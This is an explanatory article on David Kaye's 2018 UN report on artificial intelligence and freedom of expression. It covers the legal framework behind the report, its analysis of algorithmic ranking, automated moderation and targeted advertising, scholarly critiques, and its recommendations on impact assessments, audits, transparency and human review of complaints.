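# David Kaye's 2018 United Nations report on artificial intelligence and freedom of expression

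## The mandate, the law and the platforms before the report, 2014 to mid-2018

In August 2018 David Kaye, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, sent the United Nations General Assembly a 22-page report (A/73/348) on artificial intelligence (AI) and freedom of expression. Kaye was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, an unpaid independent expert. In *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, Kaye (2018) asked how existing human rights law applies to software that ranks posts and search results, removes content and targets advertisements, and recommended what governments and companies should do. People read the report as an early attempt to apply a 1966 treaty to systems that private companies run. According to Kaye, no state had yet proposed a comprehensive law on AI when he wrote it.

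### What a Special Rapporteur can do

The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 UN member states, appoints Special Rapporteurs to report on a single subject or country. They serve for up to six years, receive no UN salary and are not UN staff, according to *Independent Human Rights Experts*, a 2025 review by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. They visit countries, write to governments about alleged violations, consult experts, publish studies and speak out in public. The UN pays for some staff and travel. Many rapporteurs also receive support from foundations, universities and governments. They have reported this support since 2015, though not all of them have done so every year.

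A Special Rapporteur cannot compel a company to appear, fine a government or strike down a law. Letters to governments achieve little on average. Limon and Piccone (2014), in *Human Rights Special Procedures*, found that governments answered about half of them and that 8% of the answers led to substantive steps, or roughly one letter in 25. The post matters mainly because other people use its reports. The reports are not binding, but a court or a company's policy team can adopt their arguments. The Universal Rights Group, in *A Rough Guide to the Special Procedures of the Human Rights Council*, credits the experts with a significant part in getting human rights norms interpreted and accepted.

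The post of Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression dates from 1993, according to ARTICLE 19's *Civil society welcomes Irene Khan as new Special Rapporteur*, a joint statement by campaign groups. Kaye succeeded Frank La Rue in August 2014 and served the full six years, until Khan replaced him in 2020. He reported to the Human Rights Council in Geneva around June and to the General Assembly in New York in the autumn. The expert writes the General Assembly report, the Secretary-General forwards it with a covering note, and the Third Committee, in which every member state has a seat, considers it alongside other human rights business. Delegates can question the expert but do not vote on the findings, and the covering note does not make them UN policy.

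### Opinion, expression and the three-part test

Kaye built the AI report on article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant), which 170 states had ratified by 2018. The first paragraph of the article protects freedom of opinion, which governments may not restrict at all. The second protects freedom of expression, the right to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds", across borders and through any medium. The third allows governments to restrict expression on certain conditions.

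Because of that difference, a state shown to have interfered with an opinion cannot justify it on grounds of national security or anything else. Kaye was interested in this half of article 19 well before he turned to AI. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the promotion and protection* (Kaye, 2015), a study of encryption and his first report in the post, he noted that courts and commentators had neglected it. He argued that people now hold their opinions partly on machines, in search histories, email archives and files in the cloud, and that the right also covers forming opinions.

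What counts as interference is much less clear. In *Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003), the Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the Covenant, found that coercive "inducements of preferential treatment" can violate the right. There was little other case law, as Kaye conceded in 2018. The strongest right in article 19 therefore had no settled scope, which became a difficulty as soon as he wanted to apply it to a personalized news feed.

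For expression the law is far better settled. A restriction has to pass a three-part test:

- It needs a basis in a public law, precise enough that people can tell what it forbids and officials do not have a free hand (legality). Courts or other independent bodies should oversee how officials use it.
- It must serve an aim from a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals (legitimacy).
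- The state must show that the measure is likely to protect that aim and that nothing less intrusive would do (necessity and proportionality).

A government that bans encryption for everybody in order to catch terrorists can meet the first condition by publishing the ban in a statute, and the second because national security is a listed aim. The ban fails the third under the reasoning Kaye set out in 2015, because the police have other ways to investigate and nearly all the people who lose secure communication pose no threat.

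### Companies and the UN Guiding Principles

The Covenant binds states, but private companies run most of the big platforms. Kaye drew on article 2 of the Covenant to say that states must protect people from private parties as well as from officials. For companies' responsibilities, he used the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these, a company should commit itself publicly to human rights and avoid causing or contributing to harm. It should carry out human rights due diligence, which is continuing work to find out how its activities affect people's rights, prevent or reduce the damage, and account for what it has done. If local law conflicts with human rights, the company should respect human rights as far as it can. It should also offer a remedy to people it has harmed.

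The Guiding Principles are not binding, and Kaye's wording on this point shifted even though the Principles did not change. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the promotion and protection*, Kaye (2016) wrote that human rights law does not, as a general matter, directly govern private business. By August 2018 he was writing that companies "have responsibilities under human rights law" and that the Guiding Principles "require" certain steps of them. A company that ignored all of those steps would not have broken any treaty, so his advice to companies depended on persuasion or on states writing it into their own law.

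### From encryption to content moderation

Kaye's 2015 encryption report dealt with governments, and he promised to address companies later. His 2016 report surveyed the whole industry, from network operators and domain registries to search engines and social media. He announced it as the first of several on how private companies should protect expression. It already contains an early form of the idea behind the AI report, in a remark that search engine algorithms "dictate what users see and in what priority". In the 2017 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the promotion and protection*, Kaye moved on to the firms that provide internet access.

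Kaye's next report was on content moderation, the process by which a platform decides whether users' posts meet its rules and whether to remove or restrict them. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the promotion and protection* (Kaye, 2018) drew on 21 submissions from states and 29 from others, only one of them a company, and on visits to the headquarters of Facebook, Github, Google, Reddit and Twitter. EFF, an American digital rights group, called it the first UN report to focus on the regulation of user-generated content. It came out around the end of May 2018, and Kaye was to present it to the Council on 19 June, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *UN Human Rights Council report on platform content regulation cites and reinforces* (2018).

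Kaye complained that the companies had become "enigmatic regulators" who ran a kind of "platform law" without clear rules or proper appeals. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, had said in March that he hoped for a process that would better reflect the community's values in different places. Kaye replied that companies could find the process and the standards in human rights law, and that their own rules should meet the same test of legality, necessity and legitimacy that binds states.

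The transfer is complicated because a platform has no legislature or courts. In Kaye's version, legality for a company means rules clear enough for users to predict what will get them into trouble, backed by published data and worked examples of real decisions. He also allowed companies to consider their size, structure and function when judging whether a restriction is proportionate.

Automated moderation takes up only a few paragraphs of the June report. Kaye accepted that software helps with huge volumes of posts. He noted the wide use of hash matching to detect pictures of child sexual abuse by comparing files with digital fingerprints of known images. He doubted that it would work for "extremist" content, where so much depends on context. He also asked for rigorous audits of any moderation technology that companies build to cope with scale.

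Kaye called the AI report a "companion" to the June report, and the two overlap heavily. Their legal frameworks are nearly the same, and the AI report repeats almost word for word a phrase about the trouble machines have with linguistic and cultural differences.

### The pressure for automatic filters

Governments wanted more automation. Germany's 2017 network enforcement law (NetzDG) gave large platforms very short deadlines to remove unlawful posts and exposed them to substantial penalties. In February 2018 the British Home Office announced a tool that could reportedly detect and remove terrorist material as it was uploaded.

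On 1 March, the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), issued a recommendation on illegal content online. Kaye's two 2018 reports describe it differently. In June he wrote that the Commission had recommended legal obligations to monitor and filter content. In August he wrote that it had called on platforms to use automatic filters against terrorist content, with human review in some cases. Recommendations are not binding in EU law, though legislation can follow them.

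The European Commission proposed a copyright directive in September 2016. Its article 13 would have made platforms that host large amounts of user uploads responsible for keeping unlicensed works off their services. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its version on 25 May 2018, with six states, including Germany, voting against. Under that version, a platform without a licence could avoid liability by showing that it had made "best efforts" to keep the works off through "effective and proportionate measures".

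The text did not mention filters. Kaye thought that platforms would install them anyway, and said so to the Commission in a letter of 13 June, which the United Nations (2018) published. The letter follows the three-part test closely:

- On legality, he found phrases such as "best efforts" so vague that platforms would err on the side of blocking.
- The aim gave him no trouble. He cited the treaty right of authors to benefit from their own work.
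- Necessity was the main problem. Filters cannot recognise parody, criticism or teaching, all of which copyright law may permit, so they would stop lawful posts before publication and before any judge had looked at them. Milder methods existed, such as forwarding a complaint to the person who posted the work, or a fast court procedure.

As safeguards, the draft exempted non-profit encyclopaedias and scientific repositories, told authorities to consider a platform's size, and required platforms to handle users' complaints. Kaye judged the complaints procedure inadequate because it left companies to decide hard legal questions that belong to courts. This seems the strongest part of his case, since an appeal to the company that blocked a post is a poor substitute for an independent ruling. However, holding a court hearing for each of millions of uploads would be slow, even with a streamlined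 process.

According to CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, a committee of the European Parliament narrowly backed the key provisions on 20 June, but the full Parliament rejected the committee's negotiating mandate on 5 July by 318 votes to 278, then adopted an amended position on 12 September by 438 to 226. In his AI report, dated between the last two votes, Kaye cited article 13 as an example of states pressing for automated moderation. He renewed his objection the following March, as Freedex's *EU must align copyright reform with international human rights standards, says expert* (2019) shows.

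AI policy was discussed separately, often in terms of ethics. Governments were drafting national AI strategies and companies were writing codes of principles. Kaye found it concerning that a British parliamentary committee had produced some 200 pages on AI without once mentioning human rights. In April, the London campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International had tried to fill that gap with *Privacy and Freedom of Expression in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a scoping paper on narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task, and on machine learning in particular. The two groups thought that general AI was at least decades away and that the real problems lay in everyday uses. For instance, a moderation system trained without examples of a minority's slang may censor legitimate speech.

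Kaye took the same view of general AI, which he called "still-distant", citing the paper. He cited it three more times, on the data that smart devices collect, the consequential decisions that AI systems make about people, and the need to consider human rights when writing ethical codes. He cited a Council of Europe study, *Algorithms and Human Rights*, more often, in eight footnotes compared with four for the paper.

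### Drafting and publication

Kaye worked quickly on the AI report. He held an expert consultation in Geneva in June 2018, the same month he presented the moderation report and wrote to Brussels. A grant from the European Union supported it. Outside funding is normal for Special Rapporteurs, and it does not seem to have softened the text, in which Kaye criticises the direction of the EU's own policy. He credited "essential research and drafting" to Amos Toh, his legal adviser, who had also worked on the earlier reports, and Carly Nyst, co-author of a 2018 study of state-sponsored trolling.

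Kaye had based the encryption, industry and moderation reports on written submissions from states and civil society, but in the AI report he acknowledged only the Geneva consultation and the advice that experts had given for the moderation report. (The footnote gives that report's number as A/HRC/35/38, apparently a mistake for A/HRC/38/35.) In the other footnotes he cited mostly journalism, academic work and reports by campaign groups, and the report includes little from the companies about their own systems.

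The report is dated 29 August 2018. Kaye submitted it after the deadline "in order to reflect the most recent developments", and its first footnote cites an article published in *Science* five days before that date. The report became public in October, when it appeared on Kaye's website with a short summary (Freedex, 2018). On 26 October the UN reissued it for what it called technical reasons.

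## What the report said AI does to opinion and expression, August 2018

### What Kaye meant by AI

In paragraph 3, Kaye defined AI loosely as a "constellation" of processes and technologies that let computers help with, or take over, particular tasks that people would otherwise do. His footnote for "constellation" cites the think tank AI Now and the House of Lords report that he faulted for never mentioning human rights. He disliked the term "AI" because it suggests that machines work by the rules of human intelligence, but he kept it because companies and governments use it.

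Kaye thought general AI was "still-distant", so he dealt with narrow AI such as translation tools, voice assistants and search engines (paras. 4–5). His definition covers both a list of banned words and a model trained on millions of posts. Anyone who can see a word list can tell why it blocked a comment, but even the engineers who built a trained model may be unable to explain why it did so.

Kaye thought three features of AI called for human rights scrutiny. The first, automation, takes people out of part of a decision (para. 6). His example is a border system that flags travellers by criminal record or visa status, so that less depends on an officer's impression of their ethnicity or religion. That might reduce prejudice, but the records may also be prejudiced, and officials who trust the machine may not check. The second, data analysis, raises questions about where the data came from,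 how accurate it is and whether software can identify people in supposedly anonymous records (para. 7). The correlations it finds may also have nothing to do with causes. The third is adaptability, since a machine-learning system can reach conclusions its programmers did not foresee (para. 8). Kaye thought this unpredictability held the technology's promise but also much of its risk, because unexpected harms are hard to prevent or explain.

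Kaye was not quite consistent about how much control people keep over AI. He wrote in paragraph 4 that humans "always determine the application and use of AI outputs", but in paragraph 8 that AI is progressively excluding them from defining a system's objectives and outputs. The earlier statement is more useful to a lawyer because it leaves some person or company responsible whatever the software does.

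### Ranking and personalization

A social media feed ranks posts by how interesting or engaging each user is likely to find them, based on browsing history, demographic data, analysis of the language and mood of posts, and much else (para. 10). If a user often comments on football and scrolls past news about the local council, the system puts football at the top, the user comments again, and the new comment affects the next ranking. Council news may eventually disappear from the feed, although nobody decided to suppress it. Search works similarly, and few people will see a result that ranks low (para. 11).

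Kaye acknowledged that personalization helps people find things in an abundance of information, sometimes in more languages than before (para. 12). But he wrote that it may also reduce their exposure to opposing views, reinforce their biases and reward inflammatory content or disinformation that keeps them online. People who understand the system can also exploit it with bots or borrowed hashtags.

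The evidence for these harms is uneven. Kaye cited research on Facebook's News Feed by the World Wide Web Foundation, a campaign group, for the claim that feeds may hide critical social or political stories, and the Council of Europe's study for the influence of search engines. For the more alarming claim, about inflammatory content and disinformation, he cited a *New York Times* opinion piece about YouTube by Zeynep Tufekci and a book by James Williams on the attention economy. He gave no source for saying that ranking banishes independent content "into obscurity". In the footnote to that claim, he wrote that Facebook had announced a move towards "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018, and that outsiders could not judge the effect without better data.

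Kaye hedged most of these claims with "may", and he acknowledged that all sorts of social and cultural settings limit what people come across. He did not compare a personalized feed with the newspaper or circle of friends that a person would otherwise have relied on, though that would have been the useful comparison.

### Automated moderation

Platforms used several different tools to find posts that broke their rules (para. 13). Hash matching finds only copies of material that someone has already identified. A keyword filter looks for listed words, so it may treat an insult and a complaint about the insult alike. Natural language processing is meant to assess what a text is about, which is the most difficult task of the three.

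Kaye complained that nobody outside the companies knew how often software acted without human review. Facebook gave a partial answer that November, which the legal scholar Barrie Sander recounts in *Freedom of Expression in the Age of Online Platforms*. Its software scored posts for signs of support for ISIS or al-Qaeda. If the software's confidence was high enough to suggest that it would be more accurate than a human reviewer, Facebook removed the post automatically. Otherwise, the score determined how soon a moderator would review it.

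The benefit of automated moderation is speed at a scale human moderators cannot match. Some platforms also said their software was more accurate than people (para. 14), but Kaye gave no source or figure for this claim. He attributed the harms partly to the software and partly to incentives (para. 15). Software has trouble with context and with variations in language and culture, and its training data often carries discriminatory assumptions. A company that faces little penalty for deleting harmless posts will tend to delete too much, and vulnerable groups are likely to suffer most.

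Kaye's general point about bias has decent academic support. He cited a 2017 paper in *Science* by Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan, which found human-like biases in what software learns from ordinary text, and a law review article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. His one concrete example comes from a 2017 *Wired* article about Instagram's Kevin Systrom. Instagram's DeepText, a tool for judging whether comments were toxic, identified "Mexican" as a slur because its data associated the word with "illegal". The example shows how a bias gets into a filter, but Kaye did not say whether Instagram removed any comments because of the mistake.

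Kaye could have cited a bigger case. In 2017 YouTube introduced a machine-learning system to find extremist content and, according to Sander, removed hundreds of thousands of channels and videos documenting the war in Syria, some of them potentially valuable to human rights investigators. YouTube later worked with human rights groups to restore some of the material, and critics complained that it favoured people in Europe and the United States with closer ties to the company.

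Human review is an imperfect safeguard. Kaye pointed out that people tend to defer to a machine's decision because they assume it is objective (para. 16), and the platforms were already arguing that human review was becoming infeasible at their scale.

### Targeted advertising

Advertising pays for most of this. Users get free services in return for personal data. Companies use the data to predict what people will respond to, which lets advertisers target very small groups or even individuals (para. 17). Kaye acknowledged little benefit beyond the free services. He argued that microtargeting encourages companies to collect more data, makes it easier to manipulate people with disinformation and can exclude some people from opportunities (para. 18).

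For the last of these he relied on two investigations that the news organisation ProPublica published in late 2017. According to his footnote, one found dozens of companies using Facebook to keep job advertisements away from older workers, and the other found that Facebook was still letting housing advertisers exclude users by race. This is the most specific evidence he gave for any of the three uses, but it is rather weak evidence about AI, because the advertisers chose whom to exclude and could have done so with a simple menu of categories.

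Kaye cited no source for his broadest claim, that political microtargeting is creating a "curated worldview inhospitable to pluralistic political discourse". Targeted political messages were well known by then from the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election, but people disputed whether they changed many minds. Sander directs readers to a sceptical account.

### The right to form an opinion

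In his boldest legal argument, Kaye quoted the jurist Manfred Nowak and treated the right to form an opinion "by way of reasoning" as an essential part of the right to hold one, which article 19 makes absolute (para. 23). Re-education camps, forced neurological interventions and threats of violence clearly violate this right, and under the *Kang* decision coercive inducements may too. A news feed is very different from these. Kaye conceded that editors have always arranged front pages to influence readers and that advertisers have always tried to create desires (para. 24).

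Kaye thought that dominance and secrecy might make search ranking different from newspaper editing (para. 25). A handful of companies handle the vast majority of searches, so their rankings are very hard to avoid. Users may believe, as the companies intend, that the results are the most relevant or objective information available, and secrecy about the ranking criteria strengthens this impression. Someone who dislikes a newspaper's front page can at least see that an editor chose it and buy a different paper.

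Kaye did not go as far as calling this a violation. The issues were new, there was hardly any case law, and he found "more questions than answers" (para. 26). His caution seems justified. The right to hold opinions allows no exceptions, yet a search engine has to put its results in some order. A court would first need a way to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion, and Kaye did not supply one. He was less careful in paragraph 58, where he wrote that AI "must not invisibly supplant, manipulate or interfere with" people's ability to form opinions, as though he had settled the matter.

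### Automated removal and the three-part test

Kaye's case was stronger on freedom of expression. He set out the three-part test in paragraph 28 and then described how automation affects users, but he never applied each part of the test separately. Doing so is useful because automated removal has trouble meeting two of them.

Legality requires rules that people can understand and follow. On AI-driven platforms, Kaye wrote, users "lack access to the rules of the game" (para. 31). They cannot tell how far a platform relies on algorithms or what criteria it uses to spread or restrict a post. Kaye knew of no sophisticated method for opening automated decisions to scrutiny at scale (para. 32), so even a company that wanted to explain its decisions would have struggled. A platform may publish a clear rule against hate speech, but in practice the rule covers whatever its trained model flags.

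Necessity is harder still to establish, because the Human Rights Committee, in a passage that Sander quotes, requires a state to show the threat "in specific and individualized fashion" and to show a direct and immediate connection between the words and the danger. A filter's score shows only how closely a post resembles others that people have labelled. Kaye added that algorithms in 2018 could not detect irony or evaluate cultural context, and were therefore more likely than people to block lawful speech (para. 29). He cited the Council of Europe for this and gave no error rates.

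Even an accurate filter can be disproportionate at scale. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a filter judges 99% of posts correctly and that one post in a thousand breaks the rules. Among 100 million posts, it would catch 99,000 of the 100,000 bad ones, but it would also remove 999,000 acceptable ones, about ten for every post it correctly removed.

The legitimacy requirement is easier to meet, at least when the target is child abuse or incitement to violence. Kaye was also concerned about media diversity, which the test does not really cover. States have a duty to promote it, and opaque ranking may disadvantage independent voices without removing any content (paras. 27 and 30).

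### Privacy, discrimination and remedy

Kaye called privacy a "gateway" to freedom of opinion and expression (para. 33). Platforms can infer a person's religion, health, sexual orientation or politics from data that reveals none of these directly (para. 34). Data protection rules depend largely on consent and on using data only for a stated purpose. Neither works well once a company has reused the data in a different system, where the person can no longer correct or delete it (para. 35). People may also decide not to search for something if they suspect the search will end up in a profile.

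The Covenant guarantees equal protection as a separate right and also bans discrimination in the enjoyment of other rights (para. 36). Kaye's examples vary in quality. He took the example of racist search suggestions on YouTube from the magazine *The Outline*, and that of advertising aimed at "Jew haters" from ProPublica. He cited a conference talk by the researcher Joy Buolamwini for his statement that facial recognition makes errors up to 20% of the time for women and people with darker skin (para. 38). He cited Facebook's removal of the famous photograph of a naked Vietnamese girl fleeing napalm as an example of algorithms that ignore the public interest (para. 37). Sander describes the removal as a failure in how Facebook dealt with its users, and mentions no algorithm.

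Under the right to a remedy, a person whose rights a state has violated must be able to get a prompt, thorough and impartial investigation that can end the violation (para. 39). This assumes that people know something has happened to them. An author will probably notice if a platform deletes a post, but if the post is only ranked lower, the author may think readers weren't interested. Kaye wrote that notice to individuals is "almost inherently unavailable" for AI in the information environment (para. 40). Those who do find out may not get a reason they can understand, because even experts cannot always reconstruct one and companies keep changing their algorithms. Platforms were also beginning to let software decide complaints (para. 41), so the software that may have made a mistake, or something similar, could also review the complaint about it.

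### Do rules for states work for companies?

All of this law was written for governments, but companies own the AI systems. Kaye argued only briefly, in paragraphs 20 and 21, for extending it to companies, relying on the state's duty to protect people from private parties and on the UN Guiding Principles. He had made the argument at length in his June 2018 report on content moderation, so scholars who dispute it mostly respond to that report.

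One difficulty is that the closed list of permitted aims does not include making a profit, as Benesch (2020) notes in *But Facebook's Not a Country*. She concludes that companies cannot use the law "right off the shelf" and that somebody must first interpret it for them. Sander builds on the June report but also cites the AI report on biased data, transparency and outside review. He thinks the problem is manageable because "the rights of others" can include a company's own freedom to design its service, so a site for dog photographs may exclude cats. He would not extend this to racist sites or revenge porn, and any restriction would still have to be necessary. Even with these limits, the list no longer rules out very much if it can accommodate a company's business model.

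The fullest critique comes from the Harvard legal scholar evelyn douek (2021), in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*. She shares Kaye's aims, and she too is criticizing the June report. She argues that human rights law is clearest in the cases where platforms least need guidance. Facebook should not need a treaty to know that incitement to genocide is wrong. In hard cases, states disagree, the texts are vague, and a company lawyer can usually justify what the company already wanted to do. The company may then gain prestige from invoking human rights while changing little. The law also gives little help with huge categories of ordinary moderation. Between April and June 2020 alone, Facebook took down 35.7 million items for adult nudity. Most such material would be protected from state restriction, but a platform that had to carry spam and nudity could become unusable.

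Upload filters, which Kaye discussed in both 2018 reports, are a good test of what article 19 requires. In October 2019 the EU's highest court held that European law allows orders that may require such filtering in certain cases. The American Convention on Human Rights, a regional treaty, forbids prior restraint. Dvoskin (2019), in *Why International Human Rights Law Cannot Replace Content Moderation*, concluded from this conflict that article 19 is compatible with both approaches and so cannot be used to choose between them. When douek wrote, no decision had applied article 19 to upload filters, and there was little guidance apart from reports by experts such as Kaye.

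In *The Future of Freedom of Expression Online*, Aswad (2018) responded to the June report by comparing Twitter's hate speech rules with article 19. She found it both "feasible and desirable" for companies to base their speech codes on the article, although some points of translation needed more discussion. According to douek, Aswad answers the problem of conflicting regional rules by saying that the Guiding Principles direct companies to international law, which doesn't include regional treaties. Kaye took almost the opposite approach when he answered the charge of vagueness in 2019. He wrote that companies have "ample jurisprudence to draw from", and he listed the regional European and Inter-American courts among the sources.

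These two defences are hard to combine, because the regional case law that supplies much of the rules' detail also brings back the conflict over filters. Kaye later argued that regional interpretations cannot justify departing from the Covenant. That settles which body ranks higher, but it helps little until that body has ruled.

Aswad (2020) reports in *To Protect Freedom of Expression, Why Not Steal Victory from the Jaws* that when Facebook consulted people about its planned oversight board, Kaye and many civil society groups wanted the board to use human rights law. Others feared that this law was inconsistent and protected speech too little. Aswad replies that a state's failure to honour an obligation does not make the obligation unclear. This is fair, but douek points out that the law's claim to legitimacy rests on the consent of states, which makes it awkward to set states' disagreements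 aside.

Kaye also argued, more practically, that a company refusing to censor a post is more convincing if it can cite a treaty that binds the government making the demand than if it can cite only its own terms of service. Even douek accepts this. Facebook invoked human rights law in 2020 when it said it would challenge a Thai order to block a million-member group that criticised the king.

The critique may apply less to the AI report's sections on automation, because they depend more on whether people can find out what a system did and contest it than on fine distinctions about which speech is lawful. douek thinks these procedures are the easiest part of human rights law to apply to companies, though she adds that many other areas of law have similar requirements.

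Her point about scale is more damaging. Human rights law is typically applied to one person and one statement, whereas a large platform governs billions of items a day and is certain to make mistakes, so its designers have to choose which mistakes they prefer. In the invented example above, they could remove only the posts with the highest scores, which would leave up many of the 999,000 acceptable posts but also more of the 100,000 bad ones. The three-part test does not specify a cutoff. In June, Kaye had suggested that companies could handle appeals at scale through ombudsman programmes, perhaps shared across the industry. But an ombudsman can help only those who complain, and Kaye himself says in paragraph 40 that most people affected by these systems do not know there is anything to complain about.

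## What the report asked for and the first responses, August to November 2018

Kaye ended the report with nine recommendations, three for states and six for companies (paras. 62–70). He called them preliminary.

He asked states to do the following:

- As buyers and users of AI, consult the public and assess the effect on human rights before acquiring a system, paying particular attention to minorities, political opponents and activists. Independent experts should then audit the system regularly.
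- As regulators, apply and update existing law, especially on data protection, and pursue schemes that require businesses to carry out assessments and audits.
- Keep the market for AI competitive and the information environment diverse.

Kaye recommended that companies base their terms of service and their guidance to engineers on human rights, and tell users where AI is used. He also asked them to check both data and results for discrimination, assess new systems and consult people about them, open the systems to audit, and have people review complaints.

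### Impact assessments

Kaye wanted organisations to study how an AI system may affect people's rights before they buy, develop or use it, and wanted outsiders to check the result (para. 53). Such a study is called a human rights impact assessment. His model was a 2018 proposal from the think tank AI Now for "algorithmic impact assessments" by public agencies. As he describes it, the agency reviews the system internally and helps outside researchers test its assumptions and conclusions. Outside review is useful because an agency that has more or less decided to buy a system is not the best judge of it.

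Suppose an education ministry wants software that blocks extremist websites in schools. Before signing a contract, officials would write down what the software is for, what data trained it and whose sites it might block by mistake. Researchers would try it on their own list of sites, including minority-language news and opposition blogs. The ministry would also consult the public, including the groups most at risk (para. 54). If the ministry still bought the software, independent experts would keep checking it while it was in use.

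AI Now designed its assessment for government, and Kaye thought companies should do something similar. This is harder for a platform, which adjusts its software all the time (a footnote in the report links to an article about Google's thousands of search updates a year), than for a ministry, which makes a purchase on a particular date. It is unclear which of a platform's changes would need an assessment. Kaye did name one useful trigger, the launch of an existing system in a new market (para. 68), where a filter's designers may never have considered the local languages and politics.

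Kaye was less careful about the details. Paragraph 53 places assessments before development, but paragraph 68 places them "during the design and deployment" of a system. He said companies should publish the results but did not mention publication in the matching recommendation to states, although governments surely owe the public at least as much openness. He also did not say who should choose the outside reviewers or whether a bad result should stop a launch, so a company could follow his advice by publishing a damning assessment and still release the product.

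An assessment should look for discrimination, among other things. Kaye asked companies to correct unrepresentative samples, remove discriminatory data, compensate for data that reflect past discrimination, and monitor results (paras. 52 and 67). Monitoring conflicts somewhat with his concern for privacy. To check whether a filter removes too many posts by a religious minority, a company has to know or guess which users belong to that minority, and Kaye had objected to companies inferring people's religion.

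### Audits and trade secrets

An assessment is largely a prediction, so Kaye also wanted independent audits of systems in use (para. 55). Companies objected that audits would expose their technology to competitors. Kaye accepted that they might be right. But he agreed with AI Now that a company selling to a public agency cannot keep the system's workings secret, because the agency is accountable for what the system does. He also suggested three ways to audit an algorithm without making it public (para. 56).

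The most ambitious is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Kaye wrote only that such proofs "could conceivably" work. The company first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one algorithm without revealing it. It then generates a proof that this algorithm has some property, for instance that a user's score stays the same if the religion in their profile changes. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the algorithm. However, someone has to define the property mathematically, which is feasible for "ignores the religion field" but not for "recognises satire". An algorithm that ignores the field may also still work out a user's religion from other data.

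Escrow, an idea he took from Frank Pasquale's book *The Black Box Society*, needs less mathematics. The company gives its algorithm to outside experts who promise to keep it confidential. They can investigate questions nobody thought of in advance, a big advantage over a proof of one fixed property. But their copy soon goes out of date, and they can learn little from a ranking algorithm without the data it runs on.

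The remaining option is confidential access for a regulator, such as a telecommunications or competition authority. Kaye cited the precedent of gambling machines, whose manufacturers must submit their algorithms to regulators for audit in Australia and New Zealand. This shows that companies can operate under such a rule, but a gambling regulator can check a machine against fixed odds, and there is no agreed standard for ranking political news. It also matters which government gets access. Kaye warned of "a very real risk" that states would delegate censorship and surveillance to companies (para. 44), and an official who can inspect a news feed's ranking system may be tempted to press for changes that favor the government.

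Kaye admitted that all of these methods might face difficulties (para. 57). He asked governments to consider laws requiring auditable code and guaranteeing audit trails, or records of what a system did. The audit trail is probably the most practical idea in this part of the report. If a platform records the score, the time and the software version for every removal, an auditor can investigate a complaint without having to understand the whole model.

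In paragraph 50, Kaye advised companies to teach users about a system's existence, purpose, constitution and impact rather than its source code or training data. In paragraph 69, he wanted "all AI code fully auditable". These recommendations are compatible if users get a plain explanation and auditors get the code, which seems to be what he meant. A more serious problem than this apparent contradiction is that much of a machine-learning system's behaviour comes from its training data and the numerical settings it has learned, not its code. Kaye also recommended audits of "AI systems", which could include both the data and the settings, but he did not say so.

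### Notice and "radical transparency"

Kaye wrote that individual users should know which decisions software makes alone and which people review, and roughly how the software reaches its decisions (para. 49). They should also know when their personal data will go into a dataset for an AI system, and on what terms the company will use, store and delete it (para. 59). He suggested pop-up boxes, education campaigns and interstitials, which are pages that appear before the one a user asked for. He compared these notices to signs that warn of security cameras.

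A sign warning of a camera is useful partly because most places have no camera. Software ranks everything on a social media feed, so a notice about this would either appear constantly or go unnoticed. Kaye wrote that users need "knowledge, choice and control" (para. 58), but his measures mostly provide knowledge. For example, he did not ask platforms to offer a feed without personalization.

Kaye wanted "radical transparency" for the public as a whole about a system's effects (para. 51). On moderation, he wanted companies to publish how much content AI removes, how often human moderators approve removals that AI suggests, how often users contest removals and how often they win. He also wanted companies to release data on trends in what they display, case studies of why some content ranks above other content, and information on the sources and beneficiaries of advertising. They would also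 disclose the system's known failures and the confidence levels of its results.

These figures would have been a big improvement on what outsiders knew in 2018, but they are easy to misread. Suppose a platform's software removes a million posts in a month, users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and human reviewers restore 8,000 posts. The platform could truthfully say that it reversed only 0.8% of its removals, and a critic could truthfully say that users won 40% of their appeals. Neither figure is the error rate, because nobody has rechecked the other 980,000 posts.

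| Invented figures for one month | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed automatically | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removals appealed | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Posts restored on appeal | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrong removals that nobody appealed | 12,000 | 192,000 |
| True error rate | 2% | 20% |

The two platforms would publish identical numbers, although Filter B makes ten times as many mistakes. Even if reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the published figures show only that between 8,000 and 988,000 removals were wrong.

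Users who appeal are not a random sample. Those with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, so 40% probably overstates the share of all removals that were mistaken. But some users never notice the removal, cannot read the appeal form or would rather not draw attention to themselves. A platform could also improve its figures by hiding the form. If appeals fell to 5,000 and reviewers still restored 40% of the posts, the share of removals reversed would drop from 0.8% to 0.2% without any change to the filter.

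A random sample would work much better. If independent reviewers examined 1,000 removals chosen at random and found 50 mistakes, the true error rate would probably be between about 3.6% and 6.5%. The platform would also need a sample of posts it had left online to find out what the filter had missed. Kaye did not ask for either sample, though an auditor could take both. The rate at which moderators approve the software's suggestions has a similar weakness, because a rate of 98% could mean that the software is excellent or that tired moderators agree with whatever it suggests.

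### Human review of complaints

Kaye wanted people rather than software to review complaints about AI systems, promptly and for all users (paras. 60 and 70). Users first have to know that an algorithm was involved, even if a moderator approved its suggestion, and roughly why it reached its decision. He also wanted companies to regularly publish how many complaints they receive, what remedies they offer and how well those remedies work.

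Human review of appeals would take much less staff time than human review of every removal. At three minutes a post, the 20,000 appeals in the invented example would take 1,000 hours, compared with 50,000 hours for all one million removals. But better notices would presumably produce more appeals, so the hours would rise if the rest of Kaye's advice worked.

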